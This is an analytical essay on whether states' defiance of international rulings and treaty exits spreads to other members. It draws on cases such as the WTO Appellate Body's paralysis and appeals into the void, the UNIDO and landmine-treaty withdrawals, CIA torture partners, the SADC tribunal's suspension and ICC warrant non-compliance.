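Whether members' compliance depends on what others do varies more between individual rules than between whole treaties. A ban on child labour protects children, but a country that ignores it may also be able to export more cheaply, which gives its competitors a reason to reconsider their own compliance. Competitors have no such reason when a country ignores a ban on torture.

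The results loosely fit this expectation. Other states' conduct seems to affect compliance on nuclear weapons and in war, where a state that holds back alone could be in serious danger. It also seems to affect compliance with currency rules, where the danger is much smaller and the likely cause is competition for business. Conditional compliance may therefore depend on whether governments compete over what the rule covers, even when a violation does not directly injure other states.

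The evidence on human rights is too thin for a fair comparison. Non-compliance with the European Court of Human Rights is concentrated in a few countries, but this could reflect weak courts or poor administration as easily as indifference to what other governments do. The UN voting study mixes invasions with repression at home. About 11% of its resolutions concern a government's treatment of its own population, so the researchers could analyse those separately. If governments followed similar violators as readily on these votes as on the others, reciprocity would be a poor explanation for that behaviour.

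Contagion could still occur in human rights even if the two kinds of regime clearly differed. Kaplow accepts that one state's use of torture might weaken the norm against it and so lead to more torture elsewhere, which would be norm contagion.

### Evidence that could settle the question

The most useful cases would be breaches discovered by accident, for example through a defector or a leaked document. The breach and its discovery would fall in different years, and the discovery would be less likely to coincide with a crisis that gave everyone a reason to cheat. If members respond to the known record of others' compliance, their own compliance should fall after the discovery, and fall most among those with the most to lose by complying alone.

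Researchers could then compare members that compete with the violator with members that do not. Suppose a government is found to have paid secret export subsidies. Over the next three years, the share of members paying illegal subsidies rises from 10% to 16% among its competitors and from 10% to 12% among other members. If the two groups were otherwise alike, competition would account for 4 of the 6 points by which the competitors' share rose. The other 2 points could come from a general loss of faith in the rules or from a shared event such as a recession. Researchers could also check the same governments' compliance with rules where a foreign breach does them no harm. If that fell by as much, the cause would probably be broader than reciprocity.

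Nuclear weapons are a poor subject for this kind of study because only nine treaty members had programmes during Kaplow's period. Trade offers many more breaches, as well as published rulings, so researchers could study refusals to accept rulings separately from breaches of rules. For the nuclear cases, government archives are likely to be more informative than further statistics. Japanese records show officials weighing what other countries might do. Similar papers from South Korea, Taiwan or Libya could show whether those governments were watching the treaty's overall record, a particular enemy, or the reliability of an ally.

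## Whether it matters who rejects and what it costs them

Kaplow's nuclear study counts every violator equally. But a refusal by the United States gets more attention than one by a small country, and a refusal that ends badly for the country may discourage others from refusing. Nobody keeps a register of rejected findings, so researchers have mostly tested these ideas on exits, which have a date and usually make the news.

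### Exits as a stand-in for rejections

Leaving an organisation with proper notice is usually lawful, and the leaver gives up its vote and benefits along with its duties. A member that rejects a finding keeps its seat and most of the benefits, so other members may be more tempted to copy it. An exit can also hurt the remaining members in a way that a rejection does not, by forcing them to replace the leaver's dues or shrink the organisation. A government that can safely ignore a finding has little reason to leave, so a list of exits omits many of the most successful refusals.

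Governments also leave for reasons unrelated to any ruling. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, describe withdrawal as a last attempt to bargain for change. By some calculations, governments never carry out about 90% of their threats to leave, and about half of those that do leave come back. Bang-Jensen, in *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, distinguishes principled exits from pragmatic ones, which a simple count lumps together.

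Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that organisations with tough enforcement do not lose more members, which suggests that exits are not mainly protests against intrusive review. But their earlier article, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), cites one study that found more withdrawals from organisations with greater authority and another that found no relationship.

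### How often one exit leads to another

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news archives and other records and found 488 exits from international organisations since 1914. About 80% were withdrawals, and the rest were suspensions by the other members. The 387 withdrawals up to 2022 average three or four a year across more than 500 organisations, and the rate has not risen recently.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that most exits are one-offs, in which one state leaves one organisation over a particular complaint. When exits do cluster, it is often because a single government leaves several bodies at once. After an austerity budget in the early 2010s, Canada left the UN's tourism organisation, the tropical timber organisation and the body that oversees world's fairs. Other clusters came with political upheaval. Between 1949 and 1952, the Soviet Union and its neighbours left a series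 of global organisations as the Cold War set in.

The exception is that when a powerful state leaves, other members become more likely to leave too. In 2019, the same two scholars named contagion as one of the main factors behind withdrawals, but in their 2026 paper they write that it is not the norm. The two statements are compatible, because one exit can greatly raise a small risk of others and still usually not lead to another. Suppose each member of a 50-state organisation has a 0.1% chance of leaving in an ordinary year, and a powerful member's exit triples that chance for the other 49. The chance that none of them leaves in the following year is then 86%, compared with 95% if the powerful member had stayed.

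Withdrawals from treaties cluster more than withdrawals from organisations. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* counts 572 cases between 1945 and 2010 of a state leaving a multilateral treaty while others stayed. Only 222 of these were the first exit from a treaty, and the other 350 came after another state had left. If the 572 exits had been spread at random across the 2,579 treaties in the data, about 510 treaties would have lost at least one member, instead of 222. But this does not prove that the first leavers influenced the later ones. A large, old treaty has more members to lose, and an outdated one may lose several for the same reason.

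### The UN Industrial Development Organization

The clearest domino effect in the data began in 2012, when the United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which promotes industry in poorer countries. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas list eight members that had followed by 2017. Lithuania also left in 2012, New Zealand in 2013, Portugal and France in 2014, Belgium in 2015, Greece and Denmark in 2016, and finally Slovakia.

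Shared budget problems could explain much of this sequence. Seven of the eight followers belonged to the European Union, and several were cutting public spending after the financial crisis. A government looking for savings could have left UNIDO regardless of what Britain had done. But Britain's exit made leaving easier to defend, and each departure left fewer rich members to pay for the organisation.

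An earlier exit from UNIDO started no such wave. The United States announced in 1995 that it would leave, complaining that UNIDO was ineffective and duplicated other organisations' work. Its departure in late 1996 cost UNIDO a quarter of its budget. Keeping spending at the old level would have raised every other member's bill by a third, but UNIDO instead cut staff and reorganised. Australia left at the end of 1997. But according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, Britain and Germany decided to stay because of these reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money.

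The leaver's power cannot explain the difference, since the United States was much richer than Britain but fewer members followed it. The reforms after 1996 may have satisfied most of the members that shared the Americans' complaints. Members may also have paid more attention to a leaver whose position resembled their own. A French or Danish finance minister could learn more from Britain, another European donor, than from the United States.

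Shared grievances can produce waves of exits without any state leading them. Several countries left the International Whaling Commission after it agreed in 1982 to a moratorium on commercial whaling. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute those exits to the new policy rather than to any one state's example.

### Founders and rich members

A lead state can owe its influence to its wealth or to its role in founding the regime. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested whether organisations were more likely to die after losing a wealthy member and, separately, after losing a founding member. Their data cover 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. Withdrawals in general made no detectable difference, even when several members left together.

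The departure of a founding member was associated with a roughly fivefold increase in an organisation's risk of death the following year. This estimate probably depends on very few cases. About 0.7% of organisations died in an average year, so a fivefold risk after 74 founder exits implies only two or three deaths. In some of these cases, the exit may have been a symptom of decline. The United States and Brazil, both founders of the International Tin Council, left in 1982, when demand for tin was already falling, and the council later collapsed along with tin prices.

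Organisations that lost an economically powerful member seemed less likely to die. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the shock can prompt reform, or that the remaining members cooperate more easily without a difficult partner. The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, none of which died, and later rejoined six of them.

The statistical evidence that such exits help an organisation is weaker than it looks. The model estimates that a powerful member's exit cuts the organisation's risk of death the following year almost to zero, but estimates that extreme usually arise when a group contains no deaths. With 100 such exits and a normal death rate of 0.7%, we would expect fewer than one death even if exits had no effect. The figures are still evidence against the idea that regimes typically collapse soon after a powerful member leaves. However, an organisation can survive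 for decades while its members ignore its findings, so survival is a poor measure of compliance.

### American torture after 2001

The human rights regime offers a better test of what happens when a powerful state breaks a rule without leaving. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) abducted suspected terrorists, held them in secret prisons and tortured them. Government lawyers wrote memos that argued the Geneva Conventions did not apply to the war in Afghanistan, defined torture very narrowly and claimed that the president could override the ban on it. The government withdrew the memos in 2004, but the abuse continued until late 2007. In public, officials denied that the United States tortured anyone, so the case was closer to a quiet breach with a legal defence than to an open rejection of a finding.

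In *Breaking the Ban?*, Schmidt and Sikkink (2019) examined whether other countries then tortured more. They used scores that rate each country's use of torture from 0 to 2, based on annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. The scores cover 202 countries from 1981 to 2011. On average, torture increased during the 1980s. After 2000, the global level was about flat and may have fallen slightly.

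They found a different pattern when they separated out 40 governments that had helped the CIA by seizing people, hosting secret prisons or torturing prisoners on its behalf. Before 2001, these countries' average score did not differ significantly from that of the rest, but afterwards their record worsened relative to the others. A flat global average can hide such a change. If the 40 partners' average rose by 0.2 points and the other countries' scores stayed the same, the average for all 202 countries would rise by only 0.04.

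Schmidt and Sikkink doubt that the increase occurred because publicity about the CIA programme led human rights monitors to examine the partners more closely. The Council of Europe published a detailed inquiry into European involvement in 2007, yet almost all the countries behind a jump in the scores in 2006–2007 were outside Europe.

American arguments also spread. In 2004, a European Union official said that Sudan had borrowed the American concept of "illegal combatants" to justify some of its actions. The government of Comoros used the American euphemism "enhanced interrogation techniques" for its treatment of detainees after an alleged coup attempt. When a US official complained about abuses in The Gambia in 2006, the speaker of its parliament compared his country's policies with those at the American prison camp at Guantánamo Bay. These governments may have used the American example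 more as an excuse than as a source of new ideas, since many states tortured prisoners before 2001.

Other governments defended the ban on torture. After 2000, 26 states formally objected to reservations that ten countries, including the United States, had attached to the UN Convention against Torture. The objections concerned the terms on which countries had joined the treaty, not the CIA's conduct, so they are only indirect evidence of a reaction to American torture. Qatar later withdrew its reservations, perhaps because of the objections. Some governments went further and limited their cooperation with the United States. The Dutch delayed sending special forces to Afghanistan for nearly two and a half years, partly because they feared that prisoners captured by their troops would end up at Guantánamo. Finland's parliament held up an extradition treaty until 2007.

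No government publicly praised torture or announced that the ban no longer applied. China, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba used the American record to argue that the United States had no right to criticise them. In making that argument, they treated the rule as valid.

### Collaboration or example

The increase in torture among the CIA programme's partners points to direct collaboration, rather than the example the United States set, as the cause. Every government could see that example once the photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq appeared in 2004, so if it had been enough on its own, torture should have increased among countries outside the programme too. A government that tortures prisoners for the United States has good reason to think Washington will overlook how it treats its own prisoners.

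Schmidt and Sikkink (2018), in *Partners in Crime*, found that human rights practices worsened in authoritarian countries that collaborated, with no similar decline in democratic ones. They think officials in democracies held back because they expected to answer for abuses in court or at elections. That expectation proved reasonable. In 2009, an Italian court convicted 23 Americans and two Italians over the kidnapping of an Egyptian in Milan, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled against several governments that had helped the CIA.

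A growing threat from armed groups could still explain both the partnerships with the CIA and the increase in torture. The CIA wanted partners where it expected to find terrorists, and governments there may have faced growing threats of their own. Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia adopted secret detention and rendition, the transfer of prisoners without legal process, while fighting armed groups in the Horn of Africa. Partners and non-partners had similar scores before 2001, which rules out a long-standing difference in how much they tortured, but not a threat that grew later.

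Another 13 governments helped only by letting CIA flights land, refuel or cross their airspace. Researchers could compare them with active partners, ideally ones facing similar threats. If torture worsened only among the active partners, that would strengthen the case that collaboration was the cause. If it worsened equally among the 13, a shared security threat or a general loosening of American pressure would be a more likely explanation.

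On present evidence, a powerful state's breach seems most dangerous when the state recruits others to take part. Most open rejections do not involve recruitment. When China rejected the South China Sea award, it sought statements of support but did not need other governments to break the law of the sea on its behalf.

### Learning from what happens to the first defier

Another member's refusal can also discourage defiance. Suppose a government would gain 5 from refusing a finding but guesses that it would lose 6, so it complies. Then another member refuses a similar finding and loses only 2. If the government averages that figure with its own guess, it now expects to lose 4 and prefers to refuse. If the other member had lost 10, the government would expect to lose 8 and would have more reason to comply than before.

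*Brexit domino?* (Walter, 2020) found both effects among voters watching Britain leave the European Union. Six waves of surveys between July 2017 and December 2019 covered 58,959 people in the 27 remaining member states. Respondents said how they thought Brexit would turn out for Britain and how they would vote in a referendum on their own country's membership. About a quarter would have voted to leave.

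People who expected Britain to become much better off scored about 0.8 points higher on a four-point scale of support for leaving than those who expected it to become much worse off. The comparison controls for their general opinion of the EU, but wanting to leave may still lead people to believe that Brexit will succeed.

Changes over time are more persuasive. Support for leaving fell after Britain failed to depart on schedule in March 2019, and it recovered somewhat once the British government secured a deal. But six survey waves are too few to rule out the possibility that other events in the same months moved opinion.

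Switzerland provided a sharper test because its voters regularly decide on agreements with the EU. Walter surveyed one group of Swiss voters just before the missed deadline and another about two weeks later, after the EU had extended it. Support for ending Switzerland's main treaties with the EU fell by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale, and opposition to a new agreement fell by about 0.07. Support for two other anti-EU positions also fell, but by too little to rule out chance. Supporters of the Swiss People's Party, which had long opposed closer ties with the EU, hardly changed their views.

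These shifts are modest, even though Brexit was unusually easy to learn from. Newspapers covered it for years, and the costs appeared before the departure was complete. Few people outside government follow a dispute over a tribunal's finding so closely. Officials do, but they may react differently from voters.

Foreign examples may also matter less than a country's own leaders. *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, published by Good Authority (2026), describes survey experiments on the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Telling Argentines that their own country might leave reduced their support for the agreement, while news that the United States had left did not meaningfully change it. But a government can follow a foreign leader without waiting for its voters. Argentina's president announced in February 2025 that the country would leave the World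 Health Organization, about two weeks after President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw.

### What leaving costs

Leaving a treaty often has milder consequences for the leaver than Brexit would suggest. Schmidt measured one of them by counting how many of the multilateral treaties the leaver already belonged to were joined by other states. The study compared members of the abandoned treaty with similar non-members, before and after the exit.

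Over the seven years from a state's exit, the treaty's remaining members joined 7.9% fewer treaties with that state than they otherwise would have. The average treaty had about 25 members, which together would have made 368 such ratifications over that time. The estimated drop is therefore 29 ratifications, or roughly one per member.

Non-members barely reacted, although they also knew about the exit. Schmidt concludes that the harm comes from a damaged relationship with the states left behind, because damage to a state's reputation for keeping promises should have made everyone more cautious. After France withdrew in 1966 from an agreement on the status of allied forces in NATO, for example, its allies were angry and tried to punish it, even though they had known it would withdraw.

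Treaty exits reduced cooperation more when they attracted more attention. They reduced cooperation on other subjects only when a state left a security or economic treaty, where its departure could directly hurt the remaining members. Leaving a human rights or environmental treaty reduced cooperation only within that field.

Staying out of a treaty is an odd way to punish one member, because the government also gives up cooperation with all the others. Schmidt's measure may therefore miss harsher or more targeted responses, such as refusing to sign a bilateral deal. The data also leave out states that stopped complying without giving notice. That would exclude an open rejection, which other members might resent more than a lawful exit.

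*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) found that states that left international organisations had worse political risk ratings and lower investor confidence, and were less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The average material cost of leaving an economic organisation was limited, partly because governments tend to leave when they can afford to.

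Because of this selection, a government that watches a rich country leave while losing little learns little about what a poor country would lose by leaving. The same should be true of rejected findings. China has the trade and naval power to withstand years of criticism over the South China Sea, while a small state that copied its refusal might lose aid or investment. A powerful state's defiance attracts the most attention, but ordinary members may learn more about their own prospects when another ordinary member refuses and goes unpunished.

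### The landmine ban and Russia's neighbours

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. They cited the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus. On 1 April, Finland announced its own plan to leave. All five countries notified the United Nations between June and August, and each withdrawal took effect six months after notice.

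The location of the five countries suggests that their withdrawals had a common cause. All five border Russia, which never joined the convention. More than 160 states belonged to it at the start of 2025, and all could see that the five were leaving lawfully and with few consequences. Yet no member outside the region gave notice that year. If an easy exit were enough to make other members follow, some should have done so elsewhere.

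Influence could explain more of the timing. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but its neighbours stayed in the convention for three more years and then moved to leave within weeks of one another. Perhaps each had been reluctant to face criticism alone. Lithuania had also set a precedent in July 2024, when its parliament voted to leave a similar treaty on cluster munitions. But the security situation had also changed by early 2025. European governments had new doubts about American protection, and a ceasefire in Ukraine might have freed Russian troops to move elsewhere.

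Four of the governments acted together, so it would be wrong to count three of them as followers of the fourth. Finland is a better test of imitation because it announced its decision two weeks after the others. But Finnish leaders had been discussing withdrawal publicly since late 2024, so their neighbours' announcement may have made the decision easier without causing it.

Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty. Its land border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, compared with more than 1,300 for Finland, and it hosted the treaty negotiations. A short border would reduce the need for mines, while a founding role could make leaving more embarrassing. Norway's choice is consistent with a common cause that affected some neighbours more than others, but it also suggests that a state's attachment to a regime can keep it in despite a shared threat and the example of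 nearby allies.

Ukraine's response came closer to open defiance. Under the convention, a state's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war, so withdrawing would not have let Ukraine use mines legally during the fighting. In July 2025, it told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention's operation, although the treaty does not provide for this. Here, too, the war is enough to explain the decision without the neighbours' example.

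Russia's conduct probably explains which countries left, and coordination among them probably helps explain when. Government papers from before March 2025 could refine this estimate by showing whether Finnish or Polish officials had made leaving conditional on finding partners.

### Comparing members with findings pending

Researchers could test the effect of rejections directly by studying governments that already have a finding to answer when another member rejects one. The European Court of Human Rights would suit this approach because many governments have judgments to carry out at any given time. Some must report shortly before another country rejects a judgment and others shortly after, for reasons unrelated to the rejection.

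Suppose 80% of governments due to report in the six months before a refusal take the required steps, but only 72% of those due in the six months after it do. The 8-point drop would be evidence of contagion if the two groups had similar cases and nothing else had changed. Researchers could then repeat the comparison for refusals by powerful and ordinary members, separating refusals that led to visible penalties from those that did not.

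If compliance fell after any member refused without being punished, but held steady after punished refusals, then whether a refusal was punished would matter more than who refused. If compliance fell only after powerful members refused, even when they were punished, their example would matter more. Governments might also respond mainly to members of similar size and wealth, in which case a study of only famous refusals by great powers would miss most of the spread.

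## Whether rejection spreads by weakening the review body

One member's refusal can make defiance less risky for every member without changing what any of them thinks of the rule. Suppose a government that refuses a finding faces a 60% chance of a penalty of 10, an expected loss of 6. If an earlier refusal has left the review body short of money or judges, and the chance of a penalty falls to 40%, the expected loss falls to 4. If the gains from refusing 20 different findings were spread evenly between 0 and 10, and governments refused whenever the gain exceeded the expected loss, they would refuse 8 findings before the change and 12 after it.

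The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the best place to look for this effect, because its appeals body stopped working on a known date.

### How the WTO lost its Appellate Body

In a WTO dispute, a panel first decides whether a member has broken the trade rules. Under the GATT, the losing government could block the panel's report, and according to the Cato Institute, governments did so more often towards the end of the GATT era. The founders of the WTO made the adoption of reports practically automatic. To guard against bad reports, they added the Appellate Body, whose seven members heard appeals in groups of three. If a report is appealed, it does not bind the loser until the appeal is over.

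The United States came to think that the WTO's Appellate Body was making law. According to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, a review by Japan's trade ministry (METI), American officials complained that the body missed its 90-day deadline, let its members finish cases after their terms had ended, ruled on questions it did not need to decide and treated its own reports as precedents. They also objected to some of its rulings, such as those against "zeroing", a way of calculating duties on underpriced imports that ignores sales at higher prices.

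Appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body need consensus, so a single WTO member can block them. Appellate Body members' terms began to run out in June 2017, the United States blocked replacements, and from 11 December 2019 the body no longer had the three members it needed to hear a case. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* explains that the Biden administration continued the block. The United States stopped the selection process for the 100th time on 25 September 2026 (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

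Other governments had tried to meet the American complaints. In 2019, New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, proposed rules on the deadline, precedent and the other main points, and most members supported them. The United States rejected them, arguing that nobody had discussed why the Appellate Body had departed from its existing rules.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, but with no one to hear the case, the panel's report never becomes binding. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. Unlike the open rejections described so far, this uses a right the treaty gives every party, but the loser can still carry on as before. In September 2020, a panel ruled that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. The United States appealed and kept the tariffs.

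Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, examined the 25 WTO panel reports issued from 2020 to 2022 and found that governments had appealed 18 of them to an Appellate Body that could no longer hear appeals.

| Member that appealed | Appeals | Other side in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | China (3), Canada, South Korea, Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye |
| India | 3 | Australia, Brazil, Guatemala |
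| China | 1 | United States |
| European Union | 1 | Russia |
| Indonesia | 1 | European Union |
| Morocco | 1 | Tunisia |
| Pakistan | 1 | United Arab Emirates |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | Qatar |
| South Korea | 1 | Japan |

The United States, which had disabled the Appellate Body, thus made fewer than half of the appeals. The Dominican Republic, Panama and Türkiye have since appealed too, bringing the number of members that have done so to at least 12. In November 2025, the EU and Indonesia appealed against the same ruling on European steel duties, according to the Third World Network, a research and advocacy group in Malaysia. The United States appealed in February 2026 after losing a case that China had brought over clean-energy tax credits. It had defended the credits under an exception for public morals, without disputing that they broke the rules.

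The total number of appeals into the void is uncertain. METI counted 26 by the end of March 2025. Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, counts more than 30, probably by including several appeals that were already waiting when the body lapsed. But the head of the WTO's legal division gave a total of 25 in September 2026, four of them from the past year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). That figure may leave out appeals since withdrawn.

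Naidu calls the practice a "systemic norm of non-compliance", open to any member willing to accept the damage to its reputation. But the appeals do not prove that governments have become more defiant. Losing or dissatisfied parties appealed about 90% of panel reports before the lapse and 80% in 2020–22, including two that went to arbitration. However, an appeal that once delayed a ruling by months now blocked it indefinitely.

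It is more revealing that 17 of the 18 appeals came from governments defending their own measures. Only a losing defendant benefits from an appeal that nobody will hear, because it can keep its measure in place.

### Reports adopted and disputes settled

Some governments still accept defeat. METI's comparison of two five-year periods shows fewer cases at every stage, but more settlements:

| | 2015–19 | 2020–24 |
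|---|---|---|
| Requests for consultations, the first step in a dispute | 105 | 38 |
| Disputes in which the WTO set up a panel | 77 | 27 |
| Disputes in which members adopted a panel report | 44 | 13 |
| Disputes settled, withdrawn or otherwise ended | 11 | 20 |

Since 2020, for every report that governments have allowed to be adopted, they have appealed about two to a review body that cannot hear appeals. Settlements are harder to interpret, because a complainant that expects to win an unenforceable ruling may accept a poor deal. A settlement therefore doesn't show that the other side came to respect the rules.

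The fall in new cases could itself be a sign of a weaker body, since members have less reason to sue when the loser can block the result. Pahis thinks this was almost certainly one cause. The pandemic and the American preference for acting outside the WTO may also have contributed. New disputes have since risen a little, from fewer than 8 a year in 2020–24 to about 11 a year in the two years to March 2026, when members brought 22. In the same two years, members adopted five reports without an appeal and resolved eight other disputes themselves, according to a WTO release carried by EIN Presswire, *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*.

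A government can also stall without appealing. In April 2023, a panel ruled for Taiwan in its challenge to Indian tariffs on electronics. India and Taiwan have repeatedly asked for more time, and in 2026 members agreed to put off considering the report until 27 October, as the Third World Network reported. Such a case appears in neither the count of appeals nor the count of adopted reports.

### The appeal system some members built for themselves

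In April 2020, 19 WTO members announced the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its members promise not to block rulings in disputes with each other by appealing to the non-functioning Appellate Body. They send appeals to three arbitrators instead, whose award is binding. Under rules that address several American complaints, the arbitrators should finish within 90 days and decide only what they need to resolve the dispute. Many governments evidently shared some of Washington's criticisms but wanted to keep appeals.

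The arrangement now covers 61 of the WTO's 166 members, counting the EU and its 27 member states separately. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom among them. The United States, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Türkiye have not joined.

MPIA arbitrators had decided only two appeals by March 2026, one about Colombian duties on frozen chips and one about Chinese patent litigation. The EU and Türkiye, which is not an MPIA member, also arbitrated an appeal under similar rules. But the arrangement can work without an appeal. By March 2025, the parties to 13 disputes had agreed to use it or a close copy. Five of those disputes ended in settlement or withdrawal, four ended with members adopting the panel report, two went to arbitration and two were still before panels.

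Japan's dispute with China over stainless steel shows what such an agreement can change. Japan joined the MPIA in March 2023, during the case, and the two governments agreed in April to arbitrate any appeal. In June, the panel ruled against China's duties. China did not appeal, and it lifted the duties on Japanese steel in July 2024. It kept similar duties on steel from the EU, Indonesia and South Korea.

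Two months after accepting a ruling for Japan, China appealed into the void against a ruling for the United States over tariffs China had imposed in retaliation for Donald Trump's steel tariffs. The EU has behaved similarly. In 2022 it let members adopt a report in Türkiye's favour, after the two had agreed to arbitrate any appeal, but it appealed into the void against Russia, with which it had no such agreement.

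A government may accept one defeat and block another because it can appeal only the second to a review body that is unable to hear the case. Its general respect for trade law can't explain the difference, but there are other possible explanations. The United States had already blocked a Chinese victory, so China had little reason to honour an American one. Self-protection of the kind Dothan describes would lead to the same choice. Governments may also sign arbitration agreements mainly with partners they already intend to treat well.

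Shared grievance is a weaker explanation for most of the appeals. The EU, China and India all criticised the American block in January 2026, according to 도, in *이러려고 7년을 막았나…美 반대로 전원공석인 WTO 상소기구, 슈퍼301조 발동시 제동장치 없어*. All three wanted the Appellate Body back, but they had also taken advantage of its absence by appealing into the void. There is also no sign that the United States asked others to appeal.

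*EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (EEAS, 2026) records the EU's complaint that it had repeatedly offered Indonesia appeal arbitration in a dispute over raw materials, and that Indonesia had instead appealed into the void. This is the EU's account, but a government that mainly wanted a second opinion on a ruling could have accepted the offer. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, was still urging Indonesia to join the MPIA.

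### Southern Africa's suspended tribunal

When one government in southern Africa refused to comply with a regional court, the others responded by closing it. The court was the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), where individuals could sue member states. Mike Campbell, a white Zimbabwean farmer, challenged the seizure of his land, and dozens of other farmers joined the case. On 28 November 2008, the tribunal ruled that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to its own courts and discriminated against them by race. It ordered the government to protect those still on their farms and to compensate those it had evicted.

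The South African lawyers' journal De Rebus recounts that Zimbabwe refused to comply and attacked the SADC tribunal's legality and jurisdiction. The tribunal referred the refusal to the Summit, the meeting of SADC's heads of state, which had a duty to take "appropriate action". But the Summit generally decides by consensus, so Zimbabwe had a say in any action against it.

In August 2010, the Summit instead ordered a review of the tribunal's role, and the tribunal stopped taking new cases. On 20 May 2011, a special Summit in Windhoek extended the freeze and decided not to replace judges whose terms expired, according to IAReporter's *Southern African governments move to rein in international tribunal*. As in Geneva, governments could disable the court by leaving its seats empty. In August 2012, the leaders resolved that a new tribunal should hear only disputes between states, and in 2014 they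 adopted a protocol to that effect at a meeting in Zimbabwe.

Legal doubts about the judgment do not explain this well. Moyo (2009), who welcomed the outcome, criticised some of the tribunal's reasoning as superficial. But an international expert whom SADC appointed to review the matter confirmed that the rulings were correct, according to tralac, a trade law centre in South Africa.

The evidence that Zimbabwe sought help is better. *The Role of the SADC Tribunal in Promoting Human Right*, from the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights, describes a backlash "orchestrated by Zimbabwe". Nathan argues in *The Disbanding of the SADC Tribunal* that SADC's leaders put solidarity among governments and respect for sovereignty ahead of their formal commitment to human rights. Several of their parties had fought colonial or white-minority rule together, and land was also a sensitive subject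 in Namibia and South Africa.

The leaders acted out of more than solidarity with Zimbabwe. They could have spared it just by ignoring the tribunal's referral, but they went further and took away the right of individuals to sue any member, which protected every government from a case like Campbell. Lesotho already faced such a case, over mining leases. Zimbabwe's campaign probably succeeded because the other governments wanted this protection too.

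Only one member openly rejected a ruling. The others never had to, because there were soon no rulings to reject. Counting refusals would therefore miss most of the spread of non-compliance.

South African judges, however, let the farmers enforce an order for legal costs against a house that the Zimbabwean government owned in Cape Town. In 2018, the country's Constitutional Court ruled that President Jacob Zuma had acted unlawfully in supporting the suspension and signing the 2014 protocol. South Africa later withdrew its signature, but the tribunal did not reopen.

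### Hosts of men the International Criminal Court wants

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has never had the power to arrest anyone, so it depended on its members to enforce its 2009 warrant for Omar al-Bashir. The African Union told its own members not to cooperate. In July 2010, Chad became the first ICC member to receive al-Bashir after the warrant, and Kenya received him in August.

Between 2011 and 2017, judges at the International Criminal Court found that Malawi, Chad, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Djibouti, Uganda, South Africa and Jordan had each failed to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. The judges reported cases of non-compliance to the UN Security Council, which had referred the Darfur conflict to the court, but the Council penalised none of the countries. In December 2014, the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, suspended active investigations in Darfur, blaming the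 Council's inaction.

The lack of support also made the judges more reluctant to ask for it. When they ruled against South Africa in July 2017, they declined to refer the matter to the Council, partly because earlier referrals had achieved nothing. They did refer Jordan that December, but the appeals judges reversed the referral in 2019 because South Africa had not been referred.

It is less clear that the Council's inaction brought al-Bashir more invitations. The African Union issued its instruction before he visited Chad, when no member had yet tested the court. Later hosts could see that nothing had happened to Chad, but they already had the instruction and their ties to Sudan as reasons to invite him.

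Malawi welcomed al-Bashir in October 2011, under President Bingu wa Mutharika. Mutharika died in April 2012, and his successor, Joyce Banda, refused to receive al-Bashir at an African Union summit that Malawi was due to host that July. The union moved the summit to Ethiopia, which is not an ICC member. The court was no stronger than it had been in 2011, but Banda was trying to win back foreign donors, who had cut aid to Malawi under Mutharika.

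National courts also made hosting al-Bashir riskier for governments. In November 2011, a Kenyan judge ordered the government to arrest him if he returned. In June 2015, a court in Pretoria ordered South Africa to keep him in the country while it considered his arrest. The government let him fly out anyway, and the Supreme Court of Appeal ruled in 2016 that it had acted unlawfully. That precedent mattered in 2023, when South Africa was due to host a summit with Russian President Vladimir Putin, who was also under an ICC warrant. Opponents went to court again, and Putin took part by video instead of travelling.

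Mongolia received Putin in September 2024, and the judges ruled against it on 24 October. The court's members, the ICC Assembly of States Parties, "took note" of the finding. Hungary welcomed Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, from 3 to 6 April 2025, despite a warrant over the war in Gaza, and announced that it was leaving the court. The judges ruled against Hungary in July, according to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Referral by the Presidency of the International Criminal Court of Hungary's Non-Compliance* (2025). They said a member "cannot unilaterally decide whether or not to comply", as quoted in XpatLoop's *ICC Refers Hungary to Assembly of States Parties* (2025). Hungary was preparing to host Netanyahu again in March 2026, according to a legal project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, although its withdrawal would not take effect until June.

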